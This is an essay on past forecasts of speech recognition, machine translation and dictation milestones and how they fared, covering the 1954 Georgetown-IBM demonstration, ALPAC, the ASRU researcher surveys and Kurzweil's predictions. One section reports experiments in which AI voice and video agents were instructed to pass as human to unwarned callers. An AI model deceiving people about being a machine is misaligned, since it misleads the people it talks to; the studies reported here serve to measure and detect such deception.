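# Past forecasts of speech, translation and image recognition milestones, and how they fared

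## What was forecast, and how a forecast can be scored

Since the 1950s, researchers, engineers and technology writers have predicted when machines would transcribe speech, translate a text or recognise what is in a picture. Some of these forecasts were remarks at a demonstration, and others came from surveys of dozens or hundreds of specialists. Many of the predicted dates have now passed, so we can compare the forecasts with what happened and see whether forecasters tended to err in one direction. If the predicted dates were mostly too early, a new prediction that machines will soon lose some remaining weakness deserves some scepticism. If they were mostly too late, such a prediction deserves more trust than it usually gets. If the errors go both ways, the record is little help in judging the next forecast, beyond showing that it needs wide margins.

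The comparison takes some care, because two people who forecast "speech recognition" may have meant quite different things.

### Test scores, everyday conditions and common use

A forecast may concern a system's score on a fixed test, such as the share of words it gets wrong on an agreed set of recordings. It may also concern performance under everyday conditions, with varied accents, microphones and background noise, or common use, such as whether people will talk to their machines. Predictions of test scores and everyday performance are capability forecasts, which are claims about what a machine will be able to do. Common use is the subject of adoption forecasts, whose outcomes depend on price, habit and convenience as well as the machine's ability.

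The date when machines could recognise speech depends on the test used, and different tests can give dates decades apart. In 1967 Science News reported on a device by Genung Clapper of IBM that recognised the spoken words "one" through "nine". Machines could therefore already pass a nine-word test, though the magazine thought a computer that understood sentences was still "a long way" off. The National Academy of Sciences' *Speech Communication* (1994) still listed the "long-sought dictation machine" among the rewards of future research. Price (1998), in *Speech Trends and Predictions, or Do We Need Text?*, described systems that did reasonably well for careful speakers in fairly quiet surroundings but could degrade severely with even a little noise. Sending text messages by voice became common only with the smartphone, some four decades after Clapper's device.

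It is easy to slide from a claim about what a machine can do to a claim about how widely people will use it. A writer in Communications of the ACM recalled visiting an industry figure who dictated to his computer and saw every word appear immediately. The host predicted that keyboards would be inconsequential in a couple of years. When the visitor then remarked on the weather, the screen filled with letters that did not resemble English. The demonstration was good evidence that the machine could transcribe its owner, but it was poor evidence that it could transcribe anyone else and had almost no bearing on whether people would give up typing.

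### Forecasts made before 1990

Forecasters in the 1990s worked in fields where much of the history was embarrassing. On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer in New York that translated Russian into English. According to IBM's press release *701 Translator* (1954), an operator who knew no Russian punched more than sixty sentences onto cards, and the machine printed a translation every six or seven seconds. It had a vocabulary of 250 words and used six rules. One rule reversed a pair of words, so that *gyeneral mayor* came out as "major general". Another chose between two English translations of a word by checking the word before it.

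Leon Dostert, the Georgetown linguist behind the 1954 translation experiment with IBM, conceded that nobody could yet feed in a Russian book and get an English one out. But he forecast that in "five, perhaps three years" machine translation in "important functional areas of several languages" might well be an accomplished fact. Plumb (1954) reported in the New York Times that IBM would design a machine specially for translation, which should be ready within three to five years. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) recounts that the experiment raised expectations of high-quality translation in the near future, even though the press had recognised how small it was.

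Yehoshua Bar-Hillel did not share those expectations. By his own account, he was probably the only person in the world who worked more than half-time on machine translation in 1952. Bar-Hillel (1953) thought fully automatic, high-accuracy translation was "out of the question in the near future". In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Bar-Hillel (1960) called the early optimism an illusion. He wrote that researchers had solved many problems, but that these were the simplest ones. He now held that fully automatic, high-quality translation was unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether". He was judging machines against the average qualified translator, who makes mistakes, rather than against perfection.

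The argument for "altogether" rests on the sentence "The box was in the pen". Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, asks how a machine would translate it in a story about a boy who has been looking for his toy box. A reader knows that the pen is a playpen because toy boxes do not fit inside writing pens. Giving the machine more of the story does not help, since the story never mentions the sizes. Colleagues replied that one could supply the missing knowledge. Bar-Hillel answered that this would take a universal encyclopedia, which he called "utterly chimerical", and that even an encyclopedia would not be enough, because people infer an endless number of facts when they need them instead of storing them. For example, anyone who knows that a room holds eight chairs also knows that it holds more than five and fewer than nine.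 He granted that a machine might conceivably draw the same inferences, but he knew of no serious proposal for one. The example makes a strong case that good translation needs knowledge of the world, but the absence of a proposal in 1960 is much weaker support for "never".

Official opinion soon moved closer to his. The American government had spent some $20 million on machine translation and related work over ten years when the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, reviewed the results. Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), defined machine translation as going from source text to useful target text with no human translation or editing. By that definition nobody had achieved it for general scientific text, and the committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect" of it. In one study, readers of unedited machine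 output in physics were 21 percent slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. The committee also printed some sentences from the 1954 demonstration beside the output of four newer systems, and the 1954 sentences were more readable. The demonstration had been "deceptively encouraging" because it used simple or selected text.

ALPAC was more careful than its reputation suggests. It considered a sudden breakthrough possible but very unlikely, and it urged the government to keep funding computational linguistics as a science. Even so, Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, holds that the report ended substantial American funding of machine translation for some twenty years, and that for years afterwards an interest in the subject was something to keep quiet about.

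Speech recognition went through a similar cycle. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, foresaw a close partnership between people and computers. Communications of the ACM credits him with estimating that year that significant speech recognition would come by 1965, but it did not. In 1969 Pierce published a letter titled "Whither Speech Recognition?". Slides by the IEEE (2021), the engineers' association, quote its verdict that general-purpose recognition "seems far away". Furui (2015) summarises the reasoning in a retrospective that borrows the letter's title. On a noisy train, a native English speaker can follow a conversation that even a fluent foreigner cannot, because the native speaker is constantly guessing what people must be saying. General speech recognition would therefore require a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. This is Bar-Hillel's argument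 about the pen, applied to speech. Furui writes that Bell Laboratories stopped its speech recognition research and resumed it only several years later.

### Measuring what a machine can do

The usual measure for transcription is the word error rate, which is the number of words the system substituted, dropped or inserted, divided by the number of words the speaker said. If the speaker says "the box was in the pen" and the transcript is "well the box is in pen", the system has inserted "well", substituted "is" for "was" and dropped the second "the". Three errors in six spoken words give a word error rate of 50 percent. Because insertions count as errors, the rate can exceed 100 percent. The measure also weights all words equally, so dropping "the" raises the rate as much as dropping "not".

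A word error rate means little unless the reader knows which recordings it was measured on. A chart from ICASSP (2005), a signal-processing conference, covers the benchmark tests that DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran between 1988 and 2003, with separate curves for read, spontaneous, broadcast and conversational speech. A forecast such as "a 5 percent error rate by 2000" therefore has to specify the kind of speech.

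Researchers in image recognition have often used top-5 error, the share of images for which the correct label is not among the system's five best guesses. If a photograph shows a husky and the system's guesses are wolf, malamute, husky, fox and coyote, in that order, the photograph does not count as an error, even though the first guess was wrong.

Human parity is the claim that a system's measured score equals that of people on a stated test set. Researchers already disagreed in 1995 about how much such a comparison shows. In two papers from a conference session, published that year, some put the error rate of machines at only about ten times that of people and expected steady improvement to close the gap. Levinson disagreed with both papers when he introduced the session in *Speech recognition technology*. He argued that machines were far from human performance and that reaching it would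 take a revolution in thinking.

### Turning a forecast into a hit or a miss

A group forecast reduces many answers to one date, and "median forecast" can refer to either of two ways of doing this. The first is to find the year by which each respondent thinks a development has a 50 percent chance of happening, then take the median of those years. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, did this for 82 experts they surveyed at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The median year for reliable weather forecasts was 1975, with a quarter of the respondents before 1972 and a quarter after 1988. The second method is to combine everyone's probabilities, then find the year in which the combined probability reaches 50 percent. The two methods can give different dates. If three experts put the chance of a milestone by 1975 at 60, 50 and 1 percent, the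 median of their 50 percent years is 1975, but their average probability is only 37 percent, so the combined forecast reaches 50 percent later.

The next step is resolution, which means judging whether a machine has reached the milestone, and when. The RAND experts also considered "automated language translators", and *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (RAND, 2020) lists these among the predictions that came true. But the experts had also given a date. Gordon and Helmer list the developments in order of median year, and translators come before reliable weather forecasts, which suggests 1975 or earlier. Whether that date was right depends on what counts as a translator. In the 1960s the US Air Force already had a machine that produced rough English for human editors to correct. If that machine counts, the forecast came true almost as soon as the experts made it, but if a machine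 has to come close to a human translator's standard without editors, their date was far too early.

When forecasters state probabilities, the Brier score measures how accurate they were. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Someone who gave 80 percent to an event that happened and 30 percent to one that did not scores 0.04 and 0.09, an average of 0.065. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens, so a forecaster who scores worse than 0.25 would have done better to say 50 percent every time. Dostert's "may well be" does not give a probability, but if it is read as 70 percent and the forecast is counted as a failure, it scores 0.49.

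An early arrival can be counted as soon as it happens, but a late one can be counted only after the forecast date has passed, so a tally of settled cases can mislead. If a 2016 survey gave each of ten milestones a median year of 2030, and machines had reached three of them by 2026, the tally would show three early arrivals and no late ones. That would suggest the forecasters were too cautious. But if the other seven all came after 2030, the forecasters would have been too hopeful, because unbiased forecasts should see about half the milestones arrive before the median year and half after. A single late arrival is weak evidence of error, because the forecast itself gave it an even chance. A forecast of "never", such as Bar-Hillel's, can be proved wrong but not confirmed, because it has no end date.

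## Speech researchers' forecasts from 1997 to 2021

Speech researchers have answered the same questions about the future of their field five times since 1997, so we can see how their forecasts changed and how they turned out. The surveys took place at the IEEE's workshop on Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding (ASRU). Roger Moore, a speech scientist who later moved to the University of Sheffield, ran the first one in Santa Barbara in 1997. The field was hopeful that year. Dragon Systems had released the first commercial dictation program that accepted continuous speech in April, and IBM had released a rival in June.

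*Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003* (Moore, 2005) describes a sheet given to attendees with twelve statements and the instruction "Insert the year in which you estimate the statement will become true". Attendees could write an X for "never" and did not have to give their names. Of the 180 people at the workshop, 81 returned the sheet.

Most of the statements were forecasts about adoption, such as voice recognition being commonly available at home. Two were about machines matching people. One was that a recogniser would be as accurate as the average human transcriber, and the other was that someone could talk to a machine on the telephone for more than ten minutes without realising it was a machine. At least one statement was partly a joke, about hoarseness becoming a leading cause of absence from work and people buying keyboards as an alternative to speaking.

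The instruction specifies no probability for the year, unlike the RAND survey of 1964, so one person's "2010" might mean "more likely than not by 2010" and another's might mean "2010 if all goes well".

Moore added up the answers during the workshop and presented them to the attendees. He later described the results as "surprisingly negative". After much discussion of how funding agencies might react, those involved agreed not to publish the figures, which came out only in 2005, together with those of the second survey.

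### The future recedes, then comes closer

Researchers at the workshop took the survey again in 2003, 2009, 2015 and 2021. The original twelve statements stayed the same, and new ones brought the total to thirty by 2015. Moore and Marxer (2023), in *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, give these overall results for the original twelve:

| | 1997 | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
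| Respondents | 81 | 105 | 127 | 61 | 21 |
| Median year | 2010 | 2020 | 2028 | 2025 | 2030 |
| Years ahead of the survey | 13 | 17 | 19 | 10 | 9 |
| Answers of "never" | 17% | 22% | 28% | 17% | 2% |

Between 1997 and 2009, the median predicted date moved eighteen years later, so researchers in 2009 thought the same developments were further away than respondents had in 1997. Moore (2011) concluded in *Progress and prospects for speech technology* that the future seemed "generally no nearer" than before. One respondent in 1997 had anticipated this, answering every statement with "in 10 years" and adding that this had been "valid 25 years ago, and will remain valid for the next 25 years".

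For the first two surveys, the medians are a better guide than the means. The mean year was 2056 in 1997 and 2055 in 2003, so by that measure the forecasts had not receded. But a few people had written very distant years, which raise a mean and barely affect a median. For the telephone statement, to which someone answered 4001, the 1997 mean was 2128 and the median was 2050.

After 2009 the trend reversed. The median date forecast in 2015 was three years earlier than the one in 2009, and far fewer people answered "never". In a 2016 paper with the same main title, Moore and Marxer suggest two reasons: the launch of Apple's voice assistant Siri in 2011 and the growing success of deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. The surveys cannot test this hypothesis because the group of respondents changed each time, and a newer, more optimistic generation could also explain the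 shift. The 2009 results count somewhat against that explanation, since they showed no correlation between optimism and years in the field.

### Dictation, captions and other everyday uses

An overall median mixes easy statements with hard ones, so it is more useful to follow single statements. These are the median years for four of them, with the share of "never" answers in brackets:

| Statement | 1997 | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
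|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over half of new PCs have dictation | 2000 (0%) | 2010 (15%) | 2015 (6%) | 2016 (3%) | 2020 (0%) |
| TV captioning is automatic and pervasive | 2010 (8%) | 2012 (8%) | 2020 (13%) | 2023 (5%) | 2025 (0%) |
| Over ten minutes on the telephone without noticing a machine | 2050 (30%) | 2050 (34%) | 2050 (36%) | 2035 (5%) | 2030 (0%) |
| Accuracy equals the average human transcriber | 2020 (9%) | 2030 (19%) | 2035 (19%) | 2030 (4%) | 2030 (0%) |

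The 1997 respondents expected the statement about dictation on new PCs to come true soonest, with a median date of 2000, and none answered "never". Moore, in *Progress & Prospects in Speech Technology*, an online timeline of the field, records that Microsoft launched Windows Vista with built-in speech recognition in January 2007. Most new PCs ran Windows, so the statement came true by 2007 or soon after. Taking 2007 as the date, the 1997 median was about seven years too early, and the 2003 median of 2010 was about three years too late.

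The answers from 2009 are odd because most new PCs probably had dictation by then, yet the median respondent expected it in 2015. Perhaps people read "have dictation" as "have dictation that is worth using". They had some reason to doubt its quality. At a Microsoft demonstration for financial analysts in 2006, the Vista software transcribed "Dear Mom" as "Dear Aunt, let's set so double the killer delete select all". In 1997, many attendees had already firmly believed that most PCs would offer dictation, but they wondered how many people would choose to talk to their computers.

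Captions are harder to score. The statement required automatic captioning to be pervasive on television, and the 1997 median was 2010, thirteen years ahead (both papers by Moore and Marxer misprint this as three). The date looks excellent for online video, since Google announced machine-made captions for YouTube in November 2009 and opened them to the YouTube community in March 2010. But the respondents in 2021 evidently thought that television had not yet met the requirement, as their median was 2025. On their judgement, the 1997 forecast was at least eleven years too early. Whether 2025 was right depends on how much of television has to carry machine captions before they count as pervasive, which the statement does not specify.

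Other everyday uses also took longer than the first respondents expected. They thought that by 2002 most automated telephone menus would accept speech beyond spoken digits. Attendees in 1997 considered this a safe bet, because businesses wanted to cut costs and callers might not have a choice. Yet in a 2012 survey by Call Centre Helper, which Moore's timeline cites, only 18 percent of contact centres with automated menus used speech recognition. The median forecast for voice recognition at home was 2007, but Amazon didn't unveil its Echo speaker until late 2014. The respondents also expected voice control in cars to be as common as power windows by 2007. That median has moved later in every survey since, to 2012, 2020, 2025 and 2030.

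The same respondents thought that by 2007 people would normally book flights by talking to a machine on the telephone. By 2015 the median forecast was 2032, and 41 percent said "never". Respondents explained that the web had become a friendlier way to book. Even with a better recogniser, telephone booking would have had to compete with a web page that shows all the flights at once.

Something similar may have happened with mobile phones. In 2009 the median respondent expected most searches on them to use speech by 2025. In 2021 the median was 2042, even though respondents that year were much more hopeful about what machines would be able to do. Moore, Li and Liao (2016), in *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, put a modified version of the survey to members of the public and found them more optimistic than the experts. Yet most users preferred typing to talking, citing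 accuracy and privacy among their reasons. The early dates in the 1997 survey are therefore mainly mistakes about adoption, and only weak evidence that researchers expected too much of the machines.

### Matching a human transcriber

The 1997 respondents expected human-level transcription in 2020. In 2009 the median forecast was 2035, and almost a fifth of respondents answered "never". In January 2016 Xuedong Huang, Microsoft's chief speech scientist, said that recognition would come close to parity with people within three years, and in August 2017 he claimed that Microsoft's system had reached parity. If we accept that claim, the 1997 forecast was three years too late and the 2009 forecast was eighteen years too late.

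Most of the specialists seem not to have accepted Huang's claim of human parity as fulfilling Moore's statement, since their median forecast four years later was still 2030. A claim of human parity applies to one test set, while the statement specifies no recordings and could cover any speech that a human transcriber might handle, including strong accents and noisy rooms. We cannot date the milestone without deciding which kinds of speech it includes. The change in attitude is clearer, because by 2021 nobody in the survey doubted that machines would eventually reach the milestone.

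### Ten minutes on the telephone

Respondents gave the telephone statement the latest dates of the four, and opinion about it changed the most. In each of the first three surveys, the median date was 2050 and about a third of respondents answered "never". The share answering "never" fell to 5 percent in 2015 and to zero in 2021, when the median date was 2030.

In *Human or Machine?* (2026), Li, Gao and colleagues recorded volunteers talking with nine speech systems, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. By September 2025, 397 people had listened to recordings and judged whether one of the speakers was a human or a machine. They judged the machine to be human in 7 to 31 percent of trials, depending on the system, and real people to be human in 87 percent of trials in English and 70 percent in Chinese.

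Some features of the experiment helped the machines. The researchers left out conversations in which a system revealed that it was an AI, and they evened out the pauses so that a slow reply could not give a machine away. But the listeners knew they were trying to spot machines, which made them more suspicious than people on an ordinary call. The conversations typically lasted 20 to 60 seconds, far short of ten minutes. Raters scored the systems close to people on logic and on remembering earlier remarks, but lower on rhythm and emotion. The systems also seldom said "um" or audibly took a breath.

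In a second experiment, described in *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026) recorded 200 live video calls between paid volunteers and AI agents with synthetic faces and voices. The calls lasted about eleven minutes on average. The agents had instructions to pass as human, and nobody had warned the volunteers. Afterwards, 80.5 percent of the volunteers said they had noticed within ten seconds that they were talking to an AI, and two people (1 percent) said they had never noticed.

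Video makes the deception harder than it would be on the telephone. Two of the three clues participants mentioned most often, unnatural movement and facial expressions, were visual. But the agents also took 3.8 seconds on average to reply, compared with about a quarter of a second in ordinary English conversation, and a caller would notice that delay on the telephone too. Participants may have taken longer to recognise the AI than they reported. The researchers told them they had been talking to an AI by asking how long they took to realise it, and some may have been unwilling to admit that a machine had fooled them.

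People cannot always tell a synthetic voice from a human one. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 people judged short clips of the kind a telephone fraudster might use. They often mistook expressive AI voices for human ones, and mistook some restrained human speakers for AI. Everyday use of such voices does not test Moore's statement if the person on the phone knows they are speaking to an AI. The AI interviewer in *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), for example, discloses this in its introduction.

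Whether the statement has come true depends on how we read its opening words, "it is possible". If a machine only has to fool someone occasionally, the two people who never noticed suggest that the statement has already come true, or very nearly. If a machine has to fool most callers, the systems in these experiments would probably fail, and the 2021 median of 2030 could still prove right. The original median of 2050 looks too late on either reading, because the systems already follow a conversation well and their remaining faults are mostly in timing and delivery.

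### Methods that researchers expected to keep

In 2003 speech recognisers typically relied on two statistical techniques, n-gram language models and hidden Markov models. An n-gram model predicts the next word from the few words before it, based on how often such sequences occur in a large collection of text. After "in the", it gives "house" a higher probability than "pen" if "in the house" is more common than "in the pen". A hidden Markov model treats a recording as the output of a series of hidden states, which are roughly the successive parts of each speech sound. The recogniser searches for the series most likely to have produced the recording.

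Respondents to the 2003 survey were split over whether most systems would ever completely abandon n-grams and hidden Markov models. When asked for a date, 47 percent answered "never" for n-grams and 41 percent did so for hidden Markov models. The median answers were 2100 and 2040, respectively. Those who named a year gave much earlier dates, averaging 2022 for n-grams and 2029 for hidden Markov models.

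Researchers knew that the existing methods had problems, and a panel at the same workshop discussed whether hidden Markov models were fundamentally flawed. In *Research Challenges in the Automation of Spoken Language Interaction* (2005), Moore estimated that error rates had to fall to a fifth of their level at the time before speech could compete with other ways of entering text. Error rates had been falling by about 10 percent a year, and if that trend continued, machines would transcribe conversation well enough by 2012. But Moore distrusted this forecast, because the same calculation implied that machines should have mastered spoken letters of the alphabet by 1995, and they had not. He then estimated that the existing approach would need 100,000 to 1,000,000 hours of recorded speech to reach the target, and concluded that the field had to escape its dependence on data.

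The change of method came a few years later. In August 2011 Microsoft reported that deep neural networks had cut the word error rate on Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations, by a third, to 18.5 percent. At 10 percent a year, that cut would have taken about four years. In the 2015 survey only 9 percent answered "never" for either technique, and in 2021 nobody did. By 2025 the most accurate English systems in *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), a comparison of more than 60 systems, combined a neural network that processes the sound with a large language model that produces the text, neither of which is an n-gram model or a hidden Markov model. This makes the "never" answers look badly mistaken, although it does not prove that most systems in use have "completely abandoned" the old techniques.

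Researchers may have put human-level performance so late because they could not imagine a better method. The timing is consistent with this. Between 2009 and 2015, the share of "never" answers fell from 36 to 5 percent for the telephone statement and from 19 to 4 percent for human-level transcription, just as people gave up on n-grams and hidden Markov models. A very late date is a reasonable answer for someone who assumes that the current method will stay and can see that it has little room left to improve.

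The published figures cannot confirm this, however, because they give only totals for each statement. We do not know whether the people who expected to keep the old methods also gave late dates for human-level performance. The explanation also does not account for the forecasts that were too early, such as those for voice control in cars. And expecting a new method is not enough to get the date right. Moore called for one in 2005, but he wanted it to depend less on data, and the neural networks that replaced the old methods learn from enormous amounts of it.

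### How much weight the answers can bear

The hopeful results from 2021 come from only 21 people. The median of 21 answers is the eleventh in order, so a few different respondents could have moved it by years. The share of "never" answers fell to 2 percent, or about six answers, five of which concerned the end of speech research and the epidemic of hoarseness. The respondents were also unusual in that 62 percent of them gave their names, compared with 4 percent in 2003. People who sign a forecast may think harder about it, or they may avoid saying "never" about their own field.

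Respondents favoured round numbers. In the first four surveys the answers bunched at 2050, and in 2021 the median was exactly 2025 or 2030 for fourteen of the thirty statements. A median of 2030 in that survey may mean little more than "in about ten years". Moore saw the same habit in the first two surveys, where people tended to put hard problems a fixed distance into the future and the most common answers were about ten years ahead both times. If people answered this way, a forecast date that moves later from one survey to the next may reflect the habit as much as any new judgement about the technology.

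Some answers were not serious, such as the 1984 that someone gave in 1997 as the year when speech research would no longer be necessary. Joke answers have little effect on a median, but vague questions remain a problem. Terms such as "commonly available", "pervasive" and "the norm" are so loose that two people with identical expectations could answer ten years apart. The 2021 medians can still be tested fairly soon. If they are right, about 40 percent of the thirty statements will have come true by the next survey, due in 2027.

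## Kurzweil and other 1990s predictions of dictation and translating telephones

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, predicted that machines would master speech decades earlier than most speech researchers expected. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, though critical of his forecasts, credits him with developing speech recognition systems used around the world. He published dated predictions in *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) and *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). The 2003 ASRU survey of speech researchers included versions of six of them, so we can compare his dates with the researchers' answers.

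### What Kurzweil expected, and why

The 1990 book describes a laptop for schoolchildren that would understand ordinary spoken language. *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010) quotes the book as predicting that such a computer would become available around 2000 and that schools everywhere would use it by about 2010, since education usually adopted new computers ten years late.

In his 1999 book, Kurzweil made hundreds of predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. He predicted that by 2009 people would create most text by dictating to software, though they would still use keyboards. The software would be far more accurate than the human transcriptionists it had replaced. People would commonly use translating telephones for many pairs of languages, so that someone could speak English and a Japanese friend would hear Japanese. By 2019, most interaction with computers would be through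 gestures and spoken conversation.

Kurzweil based his dates on his "law of accelerating returns", the claim that the power and price of information technology improve exponentially and predictably. If this holds, a forecaster can work out how much computing a given sum would buy in 2009. But the law doesn't cover how much computing a machine needs to transcribe speech, when somebody will invent a method that can use it, or whether people would rather talk than type, so Kurzweil had to rely on his judgement for those parts of the forecast.

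Kurzweil's hopes for dictation seemed less eccentric in the 1990s than they do now. According to Moore's timeline of the field, Dragon's new dictation program won every major product award at the COMDEX trade show in November 1997. A year later, IBM announced it would put its own dictation program on new home computers.

### The researchers' answers

Moore and Marxer set Kurzweil's dates beside the median answers from four surveys. The share of respondents who answered "never" is in brackets.

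| Statement | Kurzweil | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most text is created by speech recognition | 2009 | 2100 (47%) | Never (56%) | 2050 (21%) | 2050 (5%) |
| Answering machines ask callers what they want and how urgent it is | 2000s | 2015 (10%) | 2020 (8%) | 2027 (5%) | 2030 (0%) |
| Most routine business transactions are with a virtual personality | 2009 | 2043 (25%) | 2060 (44%) | 2040 (16%) | 2070 (5%) |
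| Translating telephones let people talk without a shared language | 2000s | 2030 (6%) | 2040 (11%) | 2035 (0%) | 2034 (0%) |
| Most interaction with computing is by gesture and spoken conversation | 2019 | 2053 (37%) | 2100 (48%) | 2045 (15%) | 2050 (5%) |
| Pocket listening machines are commonly available to people with impaired hearing | 2019 | 2020 (3%) | 2020 (2%) | 2025 (7%) | 2026 (0%) |

The medians are later than Kurzweil's date in every cell. The closest agreement is on listening machines, which display other people's speech as text, partly because Moore and Marxer give Kurzweil's date as 2019. In his own list, he predicted that deaf people would commonly use such machines by 2009. The median of 2100 for dictated text needs some care because 47 percent of respondents answered "never", so the middle answer fell among the latest years that anyone else had named.

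The researchers first saw these statements at a bad time for their industry. Lernout & Hauspie, a Belgian speech company, had bought Dragon Systems for $587 million in stock in March 2000 and filed for bankruptcy protection that November. Moore records a consensus at a European speech conference in September 2003 that progress with current methods was slowing and companies were running out of money. At the ASRU workshop that year, the question for the industrial panel was when speech companies would be hiring again. Kurzweil had written his 1999 book during the boom. The slump may explain some of the pessimism in 2003, but it does not explain why five of the six medians were even later in 2009.

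### When telephones began to translate

Kurzweil had some evidence for his date. In 2006 IBM delivered laptop software to the American military for translating speech between English and Arabic. Jibbigo, an iPhone app that translated speech between Spanish and English, came out in October 2009, and versions for Japanese, Chinese and Iraqi Arabic followed in 2010. Kurzweil pointed out that he had predicted common rather than universal use, and that Jibbigo became the top iPhone app in Japan within days of its launch there. But reaching the top of the chart shows only that many people were curious enough to download the app. Four languages paired with English are also rather few for "many language pairs".

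The survey statement describes two people speaking to each other "across the globe", and an app on one person's phone does not obviously fit that description. Skype Translator is a better match because it translated internet calls. Microsoft launched it as a preview in December 2014 and let anyone download it from May 2015. Skype added Japanese, the language in Kurzweil's example, in April 2017.

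If we take 2014 as the date, Kurzweil's forecast was much closer than the researchers'. His "2000s" was at least five years too early, while the researchers' median forecasts from 2003 and 2009 were sixteen and twenty-six years too late.

The researchers themselves seem not to have accepted that date. In the 2015 survey, about a year after the launch, the median answer was still 2035. At least one respondent answered 2012, and so thought that translating telephones already existed. Moore and Marxer suggest that Skype Translator may be why nobody answered "never" that year, but most respondents evidently wanted something better before they would call the statement true.

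The respondents may have had a human interpreter in mind. In 2015 the organisers added a separate statement that machines could translate a voice as well as a human interpreter. Its median in 2021 was 2036, only two years later than the median for translating telephones. If respondents were treating the two statements as nearly the same, the milestone had still not been reached in 2021, which would make Kurzweil at least twelve years too early, and the professionals' dates could still turn out to be right.

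In a 2015 talk at Purdue University, Xuedong Huang of Microsoft predicted that machines would translate speech as well as a human interpreter by 2020. The median forecast in that year's survey of researchers was 2050. By 2021 the researchers' median was fourteen years earlier, but they evidently thought Huang's prediction had failed.

### Why people went on typing

Kurzweil's forecast that most text would be dictated did much worse. In 2010 he admitted that this had not happened, but he marked the prediction "partially correct" because good dictation apps had just reached mobile phones. The researchers in 2021 did not expect speech to overtake typing until 2050.

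The forecast's claim about accuracy was also too early. Microsoft did not claim to match human transcribers until October 2016, and then only on recordings of telephone conversations. Dictation is easier to transcribe, because the speaker is trying to help the machine, but software "far more" accurate than a professional transcriptionist was still some way off in 2009.

Better accuracy would probably not have made the forecast come true. Price was not much of an obstacle, since a London shop was selling an older Dragon program for £9.99 in May 1999. In August 2016 a Stanford study found that speech recognition now outperformed human typing. Yet in June that year the research firm Creative Strategies had found that only 3 percent of iPhone owners were comfortable using Siri in public. One respondent to the 2015 survey observed that people are often not good at putting their thoughts into clear,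 precise spoken sentences. Someone who types can fix a badly started sentence before anyone sees it. "Most text is created by speech recognition" is therefore a forecast about what people will adopt, and a trend in computing power is a poor guide to that.

The same applies to the forecast about gestures and conversation. In 2010 Kurzweil mentioned Kinect, a Microsoft games controller that tracked the player's body, as an early step towards virtual reality. Microsoft stopped making it in October 2017. Two years after Kurzweil's date of 2019, the researchers' median estimate was still 2050. The forecast also requires spoken conversation, so touchscreen swipes alone would not fulfil it, even if a generous judge counted them as gestures.

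The median forecast for business transactions with a virtual personality moved from 2040 in the 2015 survey to 2070 in the 2021 survey, even though far fewer respondents answered "never". The median for intelligent answering machines stayed roughly a decade away, at twelve, eleven, twelve and nine years after the four surveys.

Kurzweil was too early on dictated text, and the researchers were right to doubt him. The majority who answered "never" in 2009 may still have been too pessimistic, since only 5 percent gave that answer twelve years later. We can't tell from these cases whether the truth tends to lie between the forecasts of enthusiasts and professionals, because Kurzweil predicted 2009 and the median researcher answered "never", so any outcome after 2009 falls in between.

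Some critics made a similar mistake. In May 2010, the economics site Econlib (2010) quoted Robert Fortner's remark that the accuracy of speech recognition had "flat-lined in 2001, before reaching human levels". The post connected this with Kurzweil's over-optimism and argued that raw computer power is not enough to solve complex problems. That was fair criticism of his predictions for 2009, but it would have been a poor basis for a forecast, because Microsoft reported its gains from neural networks only fifteen months later.

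### Two scores for one forecaster

Kurzweil reviewed 147 predictions he had made for 2009 and judged 115 (78 percent) entirely correct. He called another 12 "essentially correct" because he expected them to come true within a couple of years. Including these, he claimed a success rate of 86 percent. He judged 17 others partially correct and 3 wrong.

Others judged the predictions much less generously. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, a contributor to the discussion site LessWrong, divided them into 172 statements and asked people to judge them. Eighteen people volunteered and nine did the work. Each received the statements in a different random order and rated as many as they wished on a five-point scale from "true" to "false". They rated 42 percent "true" or "weakly true" and 46 percent "false" or "weakly false". For a second group, who volunteered through a site called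 Youtopia, the corresponding figures were 30 percent and 57 percent.

The "essentially correct" category accounts for little of the gap. Without it, Kurzweil still has 78 percent, nearly double the first group's figure. His broad reading of words matters more. He marked "Most portable computers do not have keyboards" as correct by counting music players and cameras as computers. He also used the same translation app as evidence for two predictions. He rated translating telephones "essentially correct", but rated the prediction that hearing people would commonly use translating listening machines "correct".

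The volunteers had weaknesses too, since they came from LessWrong and a futurology forum, and some may not have known about recent products. Armstrong's way of dividing the text also affects the score. Kurzweil wrote in one statement that intelligent roads were in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and in the next that local roads were still mostly conventional. One assessor marked the first false and the second true, so a failed prediction earned half marks because the obvious second statement counted separately. Dividing the text can also lower a score, if several statements depend on one mistaken assumption. The twelve-point difference between the two groups gives some idea of how much the score depends on the judge, but even the more generous group's score was far from Kurzweil's figure.

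Kurzweil graded his own speech predictions unusually low. Four of his predictions for 2009 closely match statements in the ASRU survey. He rated his prediction of translating telephones "essentially correct", and those of dictated text, listening machines for the deaf, and simulated people who handle purchases and reservations "partially correct". He rated 78 percent of his whole list entirely correct, but none of these four.

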